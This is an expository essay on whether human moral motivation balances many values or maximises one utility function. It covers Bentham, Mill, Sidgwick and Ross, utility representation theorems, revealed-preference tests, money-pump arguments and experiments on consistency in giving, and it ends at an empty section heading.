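# Is human moral motivation a balance of many values or the maximising of one utility function?

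## Three different claims about moral motivation

Moral motivation is whatever moves people to do what they take to be right or good, such as sympathy, a sense of duty, loyalty to family or a wish to be fair. Philosophers, and later economists and psychologists, have long disagreed about how to model it. In some models people pursue a single quantity, usually welfare (how well lives go), while in others they balance many values, none of which reduces to the rest. The disagreement is confusing because "maximising utility" covers several claims, and someone can accept one of them while rejecting the others.

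A parent has £3,000 to spare. She could spend it on the year of music lessons she has promised her daughter, or on medical treatment for strangers abroad. She knows the treatment would do far more good, but after thinking it over, she pays for the lessons.

The utilitarian claim is that people are moved to maximise everyone's total welfare. It is named after utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone equally. The parent looks like a counterexample, because she knew the strangers stood to gain more.

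The utility-function claim is much weaker. A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. The claim is only that some such rule describes people's moral choices. The rule may count a daughter forty times as heavily as a stranger, and it does not have to measure welfare at all.

Value monism is the view that only one thing is ultimately valuable or motivating. As a claim about motives, it means that a single drive explains everything the parent does. Perhaps she only ever wanted peace of mind, and the lessons were the easiest way to get it. Value pluralists hold that several things matter or motivate and that none reduces to the others.

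One of these claims can be true of a person when the other two are false. Suppose the parent ranks her options by the sum 40*c* + *s* + 100*p*, where *c* is her daughter's gain in welfare, *s* is the strangers' total gain, and *p* is 1 if she keeps her promise and 0 if she breaks it. The lessons bring her daughter 5 units and the treatment brings the strangers 250 (the units are invented). The lessons score 200 + 100 = 300 and the treatment scores 250, so she buys the lessons. Without the promise, she would send the money abroad under the same rule. She maximises a utility function, but she is not a utilitarian, because the treatment adds more to total welfare (250 units against 5), and she is not a monist, because she cares about three separate things.

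Monism can also hold by itself. A man might care only about his own pleasure but judge it so erratically that he prefers a holiday to a car, the car to a boat, and the boat to the holiday. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the holiday would have to score higher than itself. He still has only one motive, and the welfare of others does not move him.

The utilitarian claim is harder to separate from the claim that people maximise a utility function. If people ranked every option by total welfare and always chose the top one, total welfare would be their utility function. The two claims differ only when people's choices don't match their aims. For example, a donor might sincerely aim at everyone's welfare and believe that welfare has several irreducible ingredients, such as health, friendship and knowledge. If he weighs these so differently from day to day that he chooses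 A over B, B over C and C over A, no utility function fits his choices, even though his aim is utilitarian and rests on several values.

Someone who describes moral motivation as a balance of many values therefore denies monism. They also deny the utilitarian claim if at least one of those values is something other than everyone's welfare counted equally, such as keeping a promise or a tie to one's own child. They can still accept the utility-function claim, which depends on other conditions, roughly that people can compare their options and do so consistently, so "a balance of many values" and "the maximising of one utility function" can both correctly describe the same person.

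### Motive, judgment and justification

What moves people, what they judge right and what is right are separate matters. The parent may buy the lessons while believing that she ought to have given the money away, or she may believe that she did right and be mistaken. Her bank statement is evidence about what moved her, and an interview would be evidence about what she judges right, but neither shows what she ought to have done without further argument.

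Utilitarians had their own reason to distinguish the rule for judging an action from the motive behind it. Critics complained that nobody could live up to a morality that required people always to act for the general good. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill replied in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that these critics "confound the rule of action with the motive of it". He thought people do 99 percent of what they do from motives other than duty, and rightly, so long as duty does not forbid it. In his view, a man who saves someone from drowning does the right thing even if he hopes to be paid.

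Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that the standard of rightness need not be what people consciously aim at. He thought that if experience shows general happiness is greater when people often act from other motives, utilitarians themselves should prefer those motives. Parental love is an obvious candidate, since children might well be worse off if parents felt no more for their own children than for anyone else's.

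The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross opposed utilitarianism but agreed with it on this point. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) held that duty concerns what people do, and that nobody has a duty to act from a particular motive. He therefore chose the word "beneficence" (doing good) over "benevolence" (wishing it).

Evidence about how many people are moved by total welfare therefore neither refutes nor proves utilitarianism as an account of right action. I don't think questions about motivation and right action are completely separate, though, and neither did these philosophers.

 

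Mill's proof of utilitarianism starts from psychology. He argued that the only evidence that a thing is desirable is that people desire it. Sidgwick objected that the fact that each person seeks his own happiness does not obviously imply that he ought to seek other people's. Ross relied instead on the settled moral convictions of thoughtful people, which he took to be knowledge. He therefore treated what people judge right after reflection, but not what they do in a weak moment, as evidence of what is right. Anyone who uses an experiment to argue for or against a moral theory also has to explain why the behaviour or judgments it measures are evidence of what is right, and defend that explanation.

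People can also have a strong motive to do something without judging it a duty. Ross observed that people seldom think of their own pleasure as a duty, since they want it anyway, and a very sympathetic person may likewise help others without asking whether she must. A questionnaire about moral obligations could therefore miss a parent's strongest motive.

### From Bentham to Ross

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, opened *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* by claiming that pain and pleasure alone "point out what we ought to do" and "determine what we shall do". His moral standard covers the whole community, whose interest he defined as the sum of its members' interests. But if each person is driven by their own pleasure, as Bentham is usually read to mean, then nothing in his psychology leads anyone to maximise that sum.

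Bentham did not expect people always to follow the principle of utility. He thought most people embrace it on most occasions without thinking about it, if not to order their own actions then at least to judge their own and other people's. But few, even among the most intelligent, accept it "purely and without reserve". He combined a monist account of motives with a utilitarian standard, and acknowledged how far conduct falls short of that standard.

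Mill kept happiness as the single end but included much more in it. He granted that people plainly want virtue, money, power and fame for their own sake, and he explained this by association. Money starts out no more desirable than a heap of pebbles, and people want it for what it buys. After long associating it with those satisfactions, they come to want the money itself, sometimes more than they want to spend it. Money is then no longer only a means to happiness but, in Mill's phrase, "part of the end". He counted health, music and virtue as parts of happiness too, and concluded that people desire nothing except happiness.

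This saves monism, but if wanting something for its own sake is enough to make it a part of happiness, the list of parts can grow as long as any pluralist's, and no discovery about what people want could count against the theory. Mill called the theory's truth a question of fact that practised self-observation could settle. But he also held that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact, which leaves little for self-observation to discover. He conceded that a person of confirmed virtue can act from settled habit without thinking of pleasure, even when the pains outweigh it. For Mill, pleasure explains how such a person's will first formed but need not be present in each act.

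Sidgwick thought the facts counted against the claim that people act from a single motive. A man who has fasted too long may overeat because he has an impulse to eat, even though he knows the harm will exceed the pleasure. Others have given up every enjoyment, and their lives, for fame after death, without imagining that they would be there to enjoy it. Sidgwick argued that sacrifices for truth, freedom or religion can be real losses, even though some people find a delight in such service that makes up for the loss.

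Sidgwick thought the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler overstated the case in arguing that pleasure is impossible without prior desires for other things, since many sights, sounds and smells please people who had no earlier desire for them. He also admitted that a defender of the single motive could claim that all action aims at pleasure unconsciously, which would be hard to disprove because some pleasure normally comes with getting what one wants. But the theory would then lose most of its interest, because it could no longer be used to predict what the parent will do. Even in a person who takes universal happiness as the standard, Sidgwick found the desire to do what is reasonable mixed in varying degrees with sympathy and philanthropic enthusiasm.

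Sidgwick was troubled most by a conflict within reason. That he should promote universal happiness seemed to him as certain as an axiom of arithmetic. But pursuing his own interest also seemed reasonable, and he could find no self-evident guarantee, from God or anything else, that doing his duty would always serve his interests. Where the two conflict, Sidgwick concluded, practical reason is "divided against itself", and whichever non-rational impulses are stronger will decide. The British Academy paper *The sanctions of utilitarianism* quotes a bleaker passage from the book's first edition, in which he wrote that without a solution "the Cosmos of Duty is thus really reduced to a Chaos".

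The parent's concern for her daughter is neither self-interest nor impartial concern for everyone, so it fits awkwardly into this picture. Sidgwick had examined a third method of ethics, intuitionism, which covers the ordinary rules about promises, gratitude and kin. But as Skorupski points out in *Three Methods and a Dualism*, Sidgwick grounded only self-interest and impartial concern in practical reason. He thought the everyday rules were good enough for practical guidance but too vague to serve as axioms.

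Ross put those everyday ties at the centre. He listed seven kinds of prima facie duty, without claiming the list was complete: keeping promises and not lying, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice (by which he meant distributing happiness according to merit), doing good to others, improving oneself, and not injuring others. A prima facie duty is an act that would be a full duty if it had no other morally significant features. The parent's promise gives her one such duty, and the strangers' illness gives her another.

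Ross's main argument is a test case in which keeping a promise and helping someone to whom you promised nothing would produce exactly equal amounts of good. Ross would not hesitate to keep the promise, yet if producing good were all that mattered, neither act would be better than the other. He accepted that consequences can outweigh a promise, since anyone should break a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident. But he denied that this is because the only duty is to produce the most good. He argued that such a theory leaves out the "highly personal character of duty", in which it matters whether the person who benefits is a friend, a creditor or one's own child.

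Ross gave no weights for settling conflicts between duties. He said that we study the situation until we form a considered opinion about which duty is more pressing, and that this is never more than an opinion. He answered the complaint that this is no method by saying that his main opponent, G. E. Moore, was no better placed. Moore held that the right act produces the most good, but someone choosing between knowledge and pleasure, two different goods, would still have to rely on opinion. Ross's reply shows that both views face the same difficulty, but doesn't solve it. Moore's position also shows that a person can believe in several kinds of good and still think that one should maximise the good.

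### Two meanings of "utility"

The word "utility" has changed its meaning since Bentham. In plain English it means usefulness, and *Utility* (Broome, 1991) gives the example of the Australian "ute", a useful vehicle. Bentham narrowed the word to mean a tendency to produce pleasure or happiness or to prevent their opposites. Economists later used it to summarise choices, so that an option has higher utility for someone if that person prefers it, for whatever reason.

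Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, gave the two meanings of utility separate names. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant something feels, which is close to Bentham's usage. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a choice. The difference matters because people make systematic mistakes about what would feel best. They misjudge past episodes, and can then prefer an option that is worse in some respect and better in none. They also misjudge the future. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) point out that people tend to underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances and to exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. The parent may be certain that the lessons are the right choice, and find a year later that neither she nor her daughter is any happier.

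Some writers also use "utility" to mean how good something is for a person. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, would drop this usage because he thinks it has caused mistakes in economics since the mid-twentieth century and in philosophy more recently. It would be easy to make such a mistake about the parent by reading her score of 300 for the lessons as a measure of her pleasure or of the good that the money does. The score is decision utility, and it shows that she prefers the lessons to the treatment, which scored 250.

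## When a balance of values is itself a utility function

The parent who bought the music lessons had a formula, 40*c* + *s* + 100*p*. Real people have no such formula, but they do have preferences between particular options. The useful question is which patterns of preference some utility function could reproduce. Economists and mathematicians answered most of this question in the middle of the twentieth century.

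### From preferences to numbers

Economists call a person's preferences complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or finds them equally good. Her preferences are transitive if, whenever she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she also finds A at least as good as C. If she has a finite list of options, these two conditions are enough to give her a utility function. One such function scores each option by the number of options on the list, including itself, that she finds no better than it. With five options and no ties, her favourite scores 5 and her least favourite scores 1.

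Counting does not work when the options form a continuum, as when someone can give away any amount of time or money. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that complete and transitive preferences over amounts of goods still have a utility function if they are also continuous, meaning that every strict preference still holds after small enough changes to the two options. He also showed that the function can itself be continuous, so that nearly identical options get nearly identical scores.

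Only the order of these scores matters. Squaring a set of positive scores keeps them in the same order, so a score of 300 against 150 doesn't mean that a person likes one option twice as much as the other. Her trade-off rates, however, don't change when the scores are transformed in this way. If she would give up four units of one good for one unit of another, every function that fits her preferences will imply that same rate.

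### Dividing 100 hours

A person has 100 hours to divide between her family and strangers. Each hour brings her family one unit of benefit or strangers *k* units. If she gives strangers *h* hours, her family gets 100 − *h* units and the strangers get *kh*.

Total welfare is then 100 + (*k* − 1)*h*. If *k* is greater than 1, every hour she moves to strangers raises the total, so someone who maximises total welfare gives strangers all 100 hours, whether *k* is 1.1 or 50.

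Now suppose she maximises 0.8√(family benefit) + 0.2√(stranger benefit). The square roots mean that each extra unit of benefit to a group matters less to her the more that group already has. When she moves a little time from family to strangers, she loses 0.4/√(100 − *h*) per hour on the family side and gains 0.1√*k*/√*h* per hour on the strangers' side. She stops moving time when the two are equal, which happens when *h*/(100 − *h*) = *k*/16.

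| *k* | Hours to strangers | Family benefit | Stranger benefit | Total welfare | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 94 | 6 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 160 | 400 |
| 16 | 50 | 50 | 800 | 850 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 86 | 14 | 8,621 | 8,634 | 10,000 |

She responds gradually to how much good she can do, and she always keeps some time for her family. Like the parent's formula, this is both a balance of values and one utility function, and it is not utilitarian. At *k* = 4 she passes up 240 units of welfare to keep 80 hours at home.

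Her behaviour also shows why it is hard to assign a person a single welfare weight. At *k* = 4, both groups have the same benefit, and she values one more unit for her family as much as four more for strangers. At *k* = 16, the strangers already have far more, and she values one more unit for her family as much as sixteen more for them. A researcher who measured her weight at only one of these points would get the wrong weight for the other, even though her values haven't changed.

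The gradual response comes from the square roots and has little to do with how many values she holds. If she maximised 0.8(family benefit) + 0.2(stranger benefit), she would still hold two values, but she would give every hour to her family when *k* was below 4 and every hour to strangers when it was above 4. A utilitarian might also divide the hours if the first hour with either group did more good than the tenth. If total welfare were √(100 − *h*) + √(*kh*), for example, the welfare-maximising choice at *k* = 1 would be 50 hours each. An observer who sees someone divide their time therefore can't tell whether they favour their family without also knowing how much good each hour does.

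### What a finite record of choices can show

Nobody can ask a person about every possible division of her time, but in 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved what a finite list of choices can establish. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states the result for a shopper who buys bundles of goods at various prices. The goods can also be benefits to two groups, with the hours each unit of benefit takes in place of its price.

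Someone who picks one bundle when she could have afforded another reveals that she finds the first at least as good. If the other bundle would have left her with something to spare, she reveals a strict preference for the first, because she could have had the other and a little more of everything. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any cycle of these revealed preferences that includes a strict one.

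Two choices are enough to break it. Suppose that in March a person has 100 hours and *k* is 1. She gives strangers 80 hours, so her family gets 20 units of benefit and strangers get 80. In April she has 60 hours and *k* is 3. She gives strangers 10 hours, so her family gets 50 units and strangers get 30.

In March she could have achieved April's result in 50 + 30 = 80 hours, with 20 to spare, so her choice revealed a strict preference for March's result. In April she could have achieved March's result in 20 + 80/3 ≈ 47 hours, with about 13 to spare, so her choice revealed the opposite preference. No function that gives higher scores for more benefit can fit both choices, because it would have to rank each result above the other.

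Afriat's theorem is that GARP captures everything there is to test. A record of choices passes if and only if one can find a score *u* for each chosen bundle, and a positive number *λ* for each occasion, such that for every pair of occasions *s* and *t*

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ × (cost of bundle *s* on occasion *t* − amount spent on occasion *t*).

The number *λ* acts as the value of one more hour on that occasion. For the choices above, the inequality with March as *t* gives *u*(April) ≤ *u*(March) − 20*λ*(March), so March's bundle must score higher than April's. With April as *t*, it gives *u*(March) ≤ *u*(April) − 13.3*λ*(April), which requires the opposite, so no values of *u* and *λ* satisfy both inequalities.

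When suitable numbers exist, they define the utility function. A new bundle's utility is the lowest value of the right-hand side across all recorded occasions, with the new bundle's cost in place of bundle *s*'s. Dziewulski and colleagues explain that this function is continuous, rises with every good and never has increasing returns. A computer can search for the numbers by linear programming, which makes the test practical even for long records.

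The test works only if we assume that more is better. Without that assumption, a constant utility function fits any record of choices, because a person who finds every option equally good could have chosen any of them. For moral choices, the assumption rules out spite and envy, where someone would rather strangers had less.

Passing can also mean very little if the recorded choices were too similar. If the person always had exactly 100 hours and only *k* varied, she could give strangers 50 hours at *k* = 1 and a single hour at *k* = 4 without breaking GARP. At *k* = 1, 100 hours would not have been enough to produce what she later chose (99 units for her family and 4 for strangers), so the two choices don't contradict each other. A demanding test has to vary the total as well, so that each choice limits what she can consistently choose in the others.

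### Adding risk

People often give without knowing how much good will result. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern dealt with risky options by adding an axiom called independence. If someone prefers A to B, she should also prefer a gamble that gives some chance of A and otherwise C to one that gives the same chance of B and otherwise C. The part that the two gambles share should not affect her preference.

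Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), names completeness, transitivity, continuity and a strong form of independence as axioms that together entail expected utility theory, at least for gambles with finitely many outcomes. Under this theory, a person ranks gambles by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the results. The sizes of the differences between utilities therefore matter, as well as their order. Squaring the utilities would not change her ranking of guaranteed outcomes but could change her ranking of gambles.

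A concern for fairness can conflict with independence. A mother has one concert ticket and two children who want it equally. She doesn't mind which of them goes, but she would rather toss a coin than just give the ticket to one of them. Independence implies that the coin toss is no better than either outcome, because it is a mixture of two outcomes she finds equally good. Someone who values fair procedures as well as good results may therefore have a clear ranking of outcomes without maximising expected utility, at least if "one child gets the ticket" fully describes the outcome.

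### Balances that no single function fits

Someone might give her family lexicographic priority, so that even the smallest gain for them outweighs any gain for strangers. Strangers matter only when her family does equally well either way. Her preferences are complete and transitive but not continuous. She prefers 50.001 units for her family and nothing for strangers to 50 units for her family and a million for strangers. Her preference stays the same however small the extra amount for her family becomes, but reverses when it reaches zero.

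No utility function can represent these preferences. Suppose one did. At each level of family benefit, she prefers one unit for strangers to none, so the function would give the two options different scores. The gap between any two different scores contains a fraction. The gaps for different levels cannot overlap, because she always prefers a higher family benefit, so each level would have a different fraction. But family benefit is continuous, so it has more levels than there are fractions.

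This argument depends on the top value coming in continuous degrees. If the top value is instead all-or-nothing, such as keeping a promise, a utility function is easy to find. Let *p* be 1 if a person keeps the promise and 0 if she breaks it, and let *s* be the good she does to strangers. The function *p* + *s*/(1 + *s*) always ranks keeping the promise first, because *s*/(1 + *s*) never reaches 1. So "I would never break a promise, whatever good it did" is compatible with maximising a utility function. But someone who maximised the expected value of this function would accept a 1 percent chance of breaking the promise in return for enough good. A person who refused every such gamble, however small the chance, would violate the continuity axiom of expected utility theory.

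An observer would also struggle to identify someone with lexicographic priorities, such as a person who always puts her family first. Afriat's theorem implies that if a person has complete and transitive preferences, and some slight improvement is always available to her, any finite set of her budget choices also fits a continuous utility function. The person who puts her family first meets these conditions, so her choices would look like those of someone who would sacrifice her family's interests only for a very large benefit to strangers. An observer could tell the two apart only with an endless series of offers, each better for strangers than the last.

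#### Incomplete preferences

A person may also leave some comparisons open. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) gives the example of a patient choosing between two treatments. The first should give her 20 more years of life at 70 percent quality, and the second 15 years at 90 percent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second, but a patient who knows this may still have no clear preference. This doesn't have to mean she finds the treatments equally good. If she did, an extra week of life from either one should decide her choice, and it may well not.

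The mathematician Robert Aumann thought completeness the most questionable of the utility axioms. He thought the others were merely inaccurate about real life, but, as Karni and Vierø quote him, he found completeness "hard to accept even from a normative viewpoint". In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that drops completeness. In a correction to that paper, Aumann (1964) reported that one of its theorems was false as stated and gave stronger conditions under which it holds.

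Later work replaced the single utility function with a set of them. The person prefers A to B if A scores higher on every function in the set, and has no preference if A scores higher on some and B on others. According to *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022), Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok found necessary and sufficient conditions for representing preferences over a broad class of gambles this way. The set can stand for several people who must agree, such as a couple deciding together, or for one person who can't settle on the weights.

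In the 100-hour example with *k* = 4, suppose the person can't decide whether her family's weight should be 0.8 or 0.6. The best choice is 20 hours for strangers with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and 64 hours with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Under both weightings, 10 hours is worse than 20 and 80 is worse than 64, so she can rule out anything below 20 or above 64. Between 20 and 64 hours, moving time to strangers always lowers the score under one weighting and raises it under the other, so she has no preference between any two divisions in that range.

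She will still give a particular number of hours. An observer who sees her give 40 may conclude that she prefers 40 to 30, when she just had to pick something. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a critique of how AI researchers model human values, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend describing such a person with several utilities at once, or with a range.

#### Cycles and shifting weights

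Cycles arise easily when people compare options one pair at a time. In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, a university dean can offer a candidate a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate cares about both rank and pay. When salaries are close she takes the higher rank, so she prefers the full professorship to the associate one, and the associate one to the assistant one. But the gap between $5,000 and $6,000 is too large to ignore, so she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. Her preferences form a cycle even though each comparison seems sensible.

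Letting a majority of one's values decide has the same effect. Suppose a person cares about family, strangers and honesty. From best to worst, the options are A, B, C for family; B, C, A for strangers; and C, A, B for honesty. Then A beats B on two of the three values, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. No utility function can describe these preferences, because they form a cycle. People who say they weigh considerations case by case may be doing something like this.

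The weights can also shift for no good reason. Suppose the person dividing 100 hours at *k* = 4 gives her family a weight of 0.8 if a leaflet mentions her family first, and 0.5 if it mentions strangers first. She gives strangers 20 hours after reading the first leaflet and 80 after the second. Each time, she strictly prefers the split she chooses to the other one, although she has the same options both times.

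Ordinary mistakes are less of a problem, because a model can account for them by adding noise to a single utility function. In the version that machine-learning researchers use most, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(*βU*), where *U* is the expected utility of the choice. At *β* = 0 the person chooses at random, and as *β* grows she picks the best option more reliably. But this noise can't account for the leaflets, which push everyone's answers in a predictable direction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the same objection about framing effects and several other well-known biases, which they regard as systematic departures from maximising rather than random mistakes.

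### Does any behaviour fit some function?

Sceptics object that all these failures can be explained away. The candidate who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A seems to break transitivity, but she may not if "the full professorship when the alternative was an assistant professorship" is a different outcome from "the full professorship when the alternative was an associate one". In that case no outcome appears in more than one of her comparisons, so her preferences don't form a circle and a utility function fits them. The leaflet example can be handled the same way, if "20 hours after a leaflet that began with family" counts as a separate outcome. But if anything can count as a difference between outcomes, then everyone maximises a utility function whatever they do, and the claim that they do so is empty.

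Sometimes the finer description is clearly right. The mother with the concert ticket may care how her child gets it, so "gets it after a fair toss" and "gets it because I chose him" are different outcomes for her. Once the description includes the toss, her preference no longer conflicts with independence. Banning fine descriptions would therefore go too far, but there has to be a rule about when they are allowed.

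Gustafsson proposes that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. A fair toss can therefore make two outcomes different, as long as a reasonable person may care about fairness, but the order of paragraphs in a leaflet cannot. This gives the axioms content again, but they are no longer neutral between values, because one must decide what it is reasonable to care about before one can say whether someone's preferences are consistent. A critic who thinks that fairness has no value of its own would find the mother inconsistent, while someone who thinks it does would not.

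A simpler restriction is enough when the aim is to describe behaviour rather than judge whether it is rational. The researcher fixes the description of the outcomes before seeing the choices, and keeps it coarse enough that no utility function over those outcomes would fit some possible sets of choices. GARP works this way when the record contains only benefits to each group and their costs. If a person fails the test, the researcher may add another feature, such as whether she made a promise, but the new function then has to predict her choices in cases not used to build it. The parent's term for promises, 100*p*, meets this standard because it has implications for every other promise she makes, whereas a term for "the lessons, on that particular Tuesday" would have no implications for her other choices.

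### Ought people to be coherent?

If people turn out to have cycles or gaps in their preferences, many philosophers and economists would call that a fault in the people rather than in the theory. Their best-known argument is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person with incoherent preferences worse off by her own standards.

The dean can run a money pump on his candidate. She holds the contract for the full professorship, and he offers to swap it for the assistant professorship for $20. She accepts because she prefers the assistant professorship. She then pays another $20 to swap that for the associate professorship, which she likes better still, and a third $20 to get back the full professorship, which she prefers to the associate one. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

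Gustafsson grants that she can escape the simple version by looking ahead. If she knows the plan, she can work backwards from the last offer, see where each trade leads, and stop after the first. But he shows that a different sequence traps even someone who looks ahead. In this version, the dean announces every offer at the start. She can pay $20 now to keep the full professorship and end the matter. If she declines, he will offer to swap it for the associate post, and if she declines that as well, he will offer the assistant post.

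She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take the assistant post over the full professorship. Turning down the associate post would therefore leave her with the assistant post, which she likes less, so she would take the associate post. This means that if she refuses to pay now, she will end up as an associate professor. She would rather be a full professor with $20 less, so she pays. Yet she could have kept both the full professorship and the $20 by declining all three offers. Gustafsson extends the sequence until she pays more than $1,000,000.

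The argument assumes that her choice should depend only on the options still open, not on those she has already turned down. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability. A resolute person rejects it. She decides at the start to decline every offer, and sticks to the plan. But when the last offer arrives, she must refuse a contract she prefers to the one she holds because of that earlier decision. This makes resoluteness an awkward defence of cyclic preferences.

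Incomplete preferences are much easier to defend. Take the person who can't rank 30 hours for strangers against 50 (at *k* = 4, with family weights of 0.8 and 0.6). She has signed up for 30 hours. Someone offers to change it to 50, and since she doesn't prefer 30, she may agree. They then offer to change it back to 30, but the paperwork will take an hour of her family time. One of her functions still scores this above 50 hours and the other scores it below, so again she may agree. She is now back at 30 hours but has lost an hour with her family, and both functions rank this below her original position.

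She can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She agrees to 50 hours, refuses the change back, and loses nothing. Unlike the resolute professor, she never has to act against a preference, because she has none between 50 hours and 30 hours with an hour wasted. Her rule does conflict with decision-tree separability, since it makes her past choices matter. Gustafsson, who accepts separability, believes there are compelling money pumps for completeness as well as for transitivity and independence. Someone who sees nothing irrational in taking past refusals into account has little reason to agree.

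Zhi-Xuan and colleagues side with recent critics of the coherence argument, including the philosopher Elliott Thornley, and deny that rationality requires a person to maximise expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences which satisfy certain axioms have an expected-utility representation. They did not prove that anyone who violates the axioms will lose money, which takes a separate argument with further assumptions about foresight, separability and the trades on offer. A defender can accept this and reply that the separate arguments are good, and for cyclic preferences they are. For incomplete preferences, they depend almost entirely on separability. For preferences that violate continuity, even Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump, so a person with lexicographic priorities is fairly safe from exploitation.

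None of this favours any particular set of values. A money pump depends on the structure of someone's preferences, so a person who gives her family a weight of 0.8 at every *k* is no easier to exploit than a utilitarian. Because the parent's preferences are already coherent, a philosopher who wants her to send the £3,000 abroad would have to argue that strangers deserve more weight than she gives them.

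## Experiments on whether people's moral trade-offs are consistent

The parent's preferences are coherent because they follow an invented formula. Real people's preferences may be less coherent. Researchers test this by giving people the same kind of trade-off many times at different rates and checking their answers against GARP, the consistency test from Afriat's theorem. Economists first did this with gifts of money, and later researchers with judgments about whose lives to save.

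### Gifts of money at different prices

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked 176 students from economics courses to divide tokens between themselves and another, anonymous student. In one decision, a student had 40 tokens, each worth three points if she kept it and one point if she passed it on. In another, each token was worth one point to her and three to the other student. Each point was worth 10 cents. Most students made eight of these decisions, and the 34 in the last session made eleven. The experimenters then picked one decision at random and paid out the money.

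The students gave more when giving did more good. On average they gave 8 of the 40 tokens when each was worth more to the giver, and 12.8 when each was worth more to the other student. When a token was worth the same to both, they gave about 23 percent, similar to what people gave in earlier experiments where they split a sum of money. Economists call this kind of experiment a dictator game because the recipient has no say.

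Eighteen students violated GARP or one of two related axioms, most of them only slightly. Andreoni and Miller measured the size of each violation with Afriat's index, which shows how far a person's budgets would have to shrink before the violation disappeared. A fully consistent person scores 1. The person in the last section who gave strangers 80 hours in March and 10 in April would score 0.80, because in March she could have had April's result for 80 of her 100 hours. Fourteen of the eighteen students also scored 1, because a tiny change in their choices would have removed the violation. Only three scored below 0.95.

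Students who passed the test wanted very different things. Forty of the 176 (22.7 percent) always kept everything. Another 25 (14.2 percent) always made the two payoffs equal. If such a student has 40 tokens, each worth three points to her and one to the other student, she keeps 10 and passes 30, so that each gets 30 points, although keeping all 40 would have produced 120 points in total. Eleven students (6.2 percent) gave every token to whoever would get more from it, which maximises the total. They come closest to being utilitarians, although utilitarianism is concerned with everyone's welfare rather than the combined earnings of two students.

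The remaining 57 percent fell in between. Andreoni and Miller grouped them by the closest of the three patterns and fitted a utility function to each group. They then used all these functions, weighted by how common each type was, to predict behaviour in other people's experiments. The predictions were close to the average giving in several other dictator games. This is better evidence than the low number of violations, because we would have no reason to expect a function that only redescribed the students' choices to work elsewhere.

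In the last session, Andreoni and Miller also tested GARP's assumption that more is better. They fixed how many tokens each person got and let the student choose what a token was worth, from nothing to 10 cents. A student with 10 tokens might be paired with someone who had 130. At 10 cents a token, she would get $1 and the other person $13; at 6 cents, she would get 60 cents and the other person $7.80. Eight of the 34 students chose less than 10 cents at least once, usually when they had fewer tokens than the other person. No utility function that always rises with both payoffs can fit those choices.

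### Fifty choices each

A person who makes only eight decisions has few chances to contradict herself. Andreoni and Miller simulated people who chose at random, and 78.1 percent of them failed the consistency test with eight decisions, compared with 94.7 percent with eleven. Most students took the eight-decision version, which more than one in five random choosers would have passed.

Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, made the test much harder. Each of 76 Berkeley students saw 50 randomly drawn budgets on a computer graph and clicked on the division they wanted. Only eight students never violated GARP, and all eight kept everything every time, so everyone who gave anything away made inconsistent choices at least once.

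Most of these contradictions were small. On Afriat's index, 54 of the 76 students (71 percent) scored above 0.90 and 41 scored above 0.95. Fisman and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people choosing at random from 50 budgets. The simulated people averaged 0.60, and only 12 scored above 0.90. But random choosers averaged 0.91 when they had only eight budgets, so a score of 0.91 is much more impressive after 50 decisions than after eight.

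Whether the Berkeley students maximised utility functions depends on how much error we allow. If the standard is perfect consistency, no generous student did. But the students' choices were much more orderly than random choices would be, and a utility function with a little noise describes most of them well.

The students also differed from one another about as much as Andreoni and Miller's had. Twenty were entirely selfish, two maximised the total and two kept the payoffs nearly equal. Fisman and colleagues fitted a separate function to each of 45 students, leaving out those who had chosen erratically or kept almost everything. Excluding students with one of the simple patterns, 22 leaned towards raising the total, so they kept a larger share of the budget when giving was expensive. Another 14 leaned towards narrowing the gap, so they kept a smaller share when giving was expensive. Even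 if each person has a utility function, a single function for everyone would therefore describe most individuals wrongly.

Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund concluded in their review article *Altruism in Experiments* (2007) that altruistic choices seem to follow the same regularities as people's choices of goods for themselves. This conclusion fits both experiments but does not explain why people give.

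In *Testing Motives for Charitable Giving*, Deb, Gazzale and Kotchen (2012) asked participants to divide tokens between themselves and a small local charity. The participants of main interest knew what other people had given when they faced the same choices. Deb and colleagues then tested which motives could have produced each person's decisions, adjusting for how easy each model was to satisfy. A model in which people cared only about the total amount the charity received fitted 58 percent of them, and one in which they cared only about their own act of giving fitted 50 percent. A model with both concerns fitted 72 percent. Models in which people compared their donations or their own spending with other people's fitted the most, at 80 and 81 percent.

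These figures add up to far more than 100 percent because one person's choices often fit several motives. Consistent choices therefore can't show whether one value or several motivate a person.

### The war dilemma

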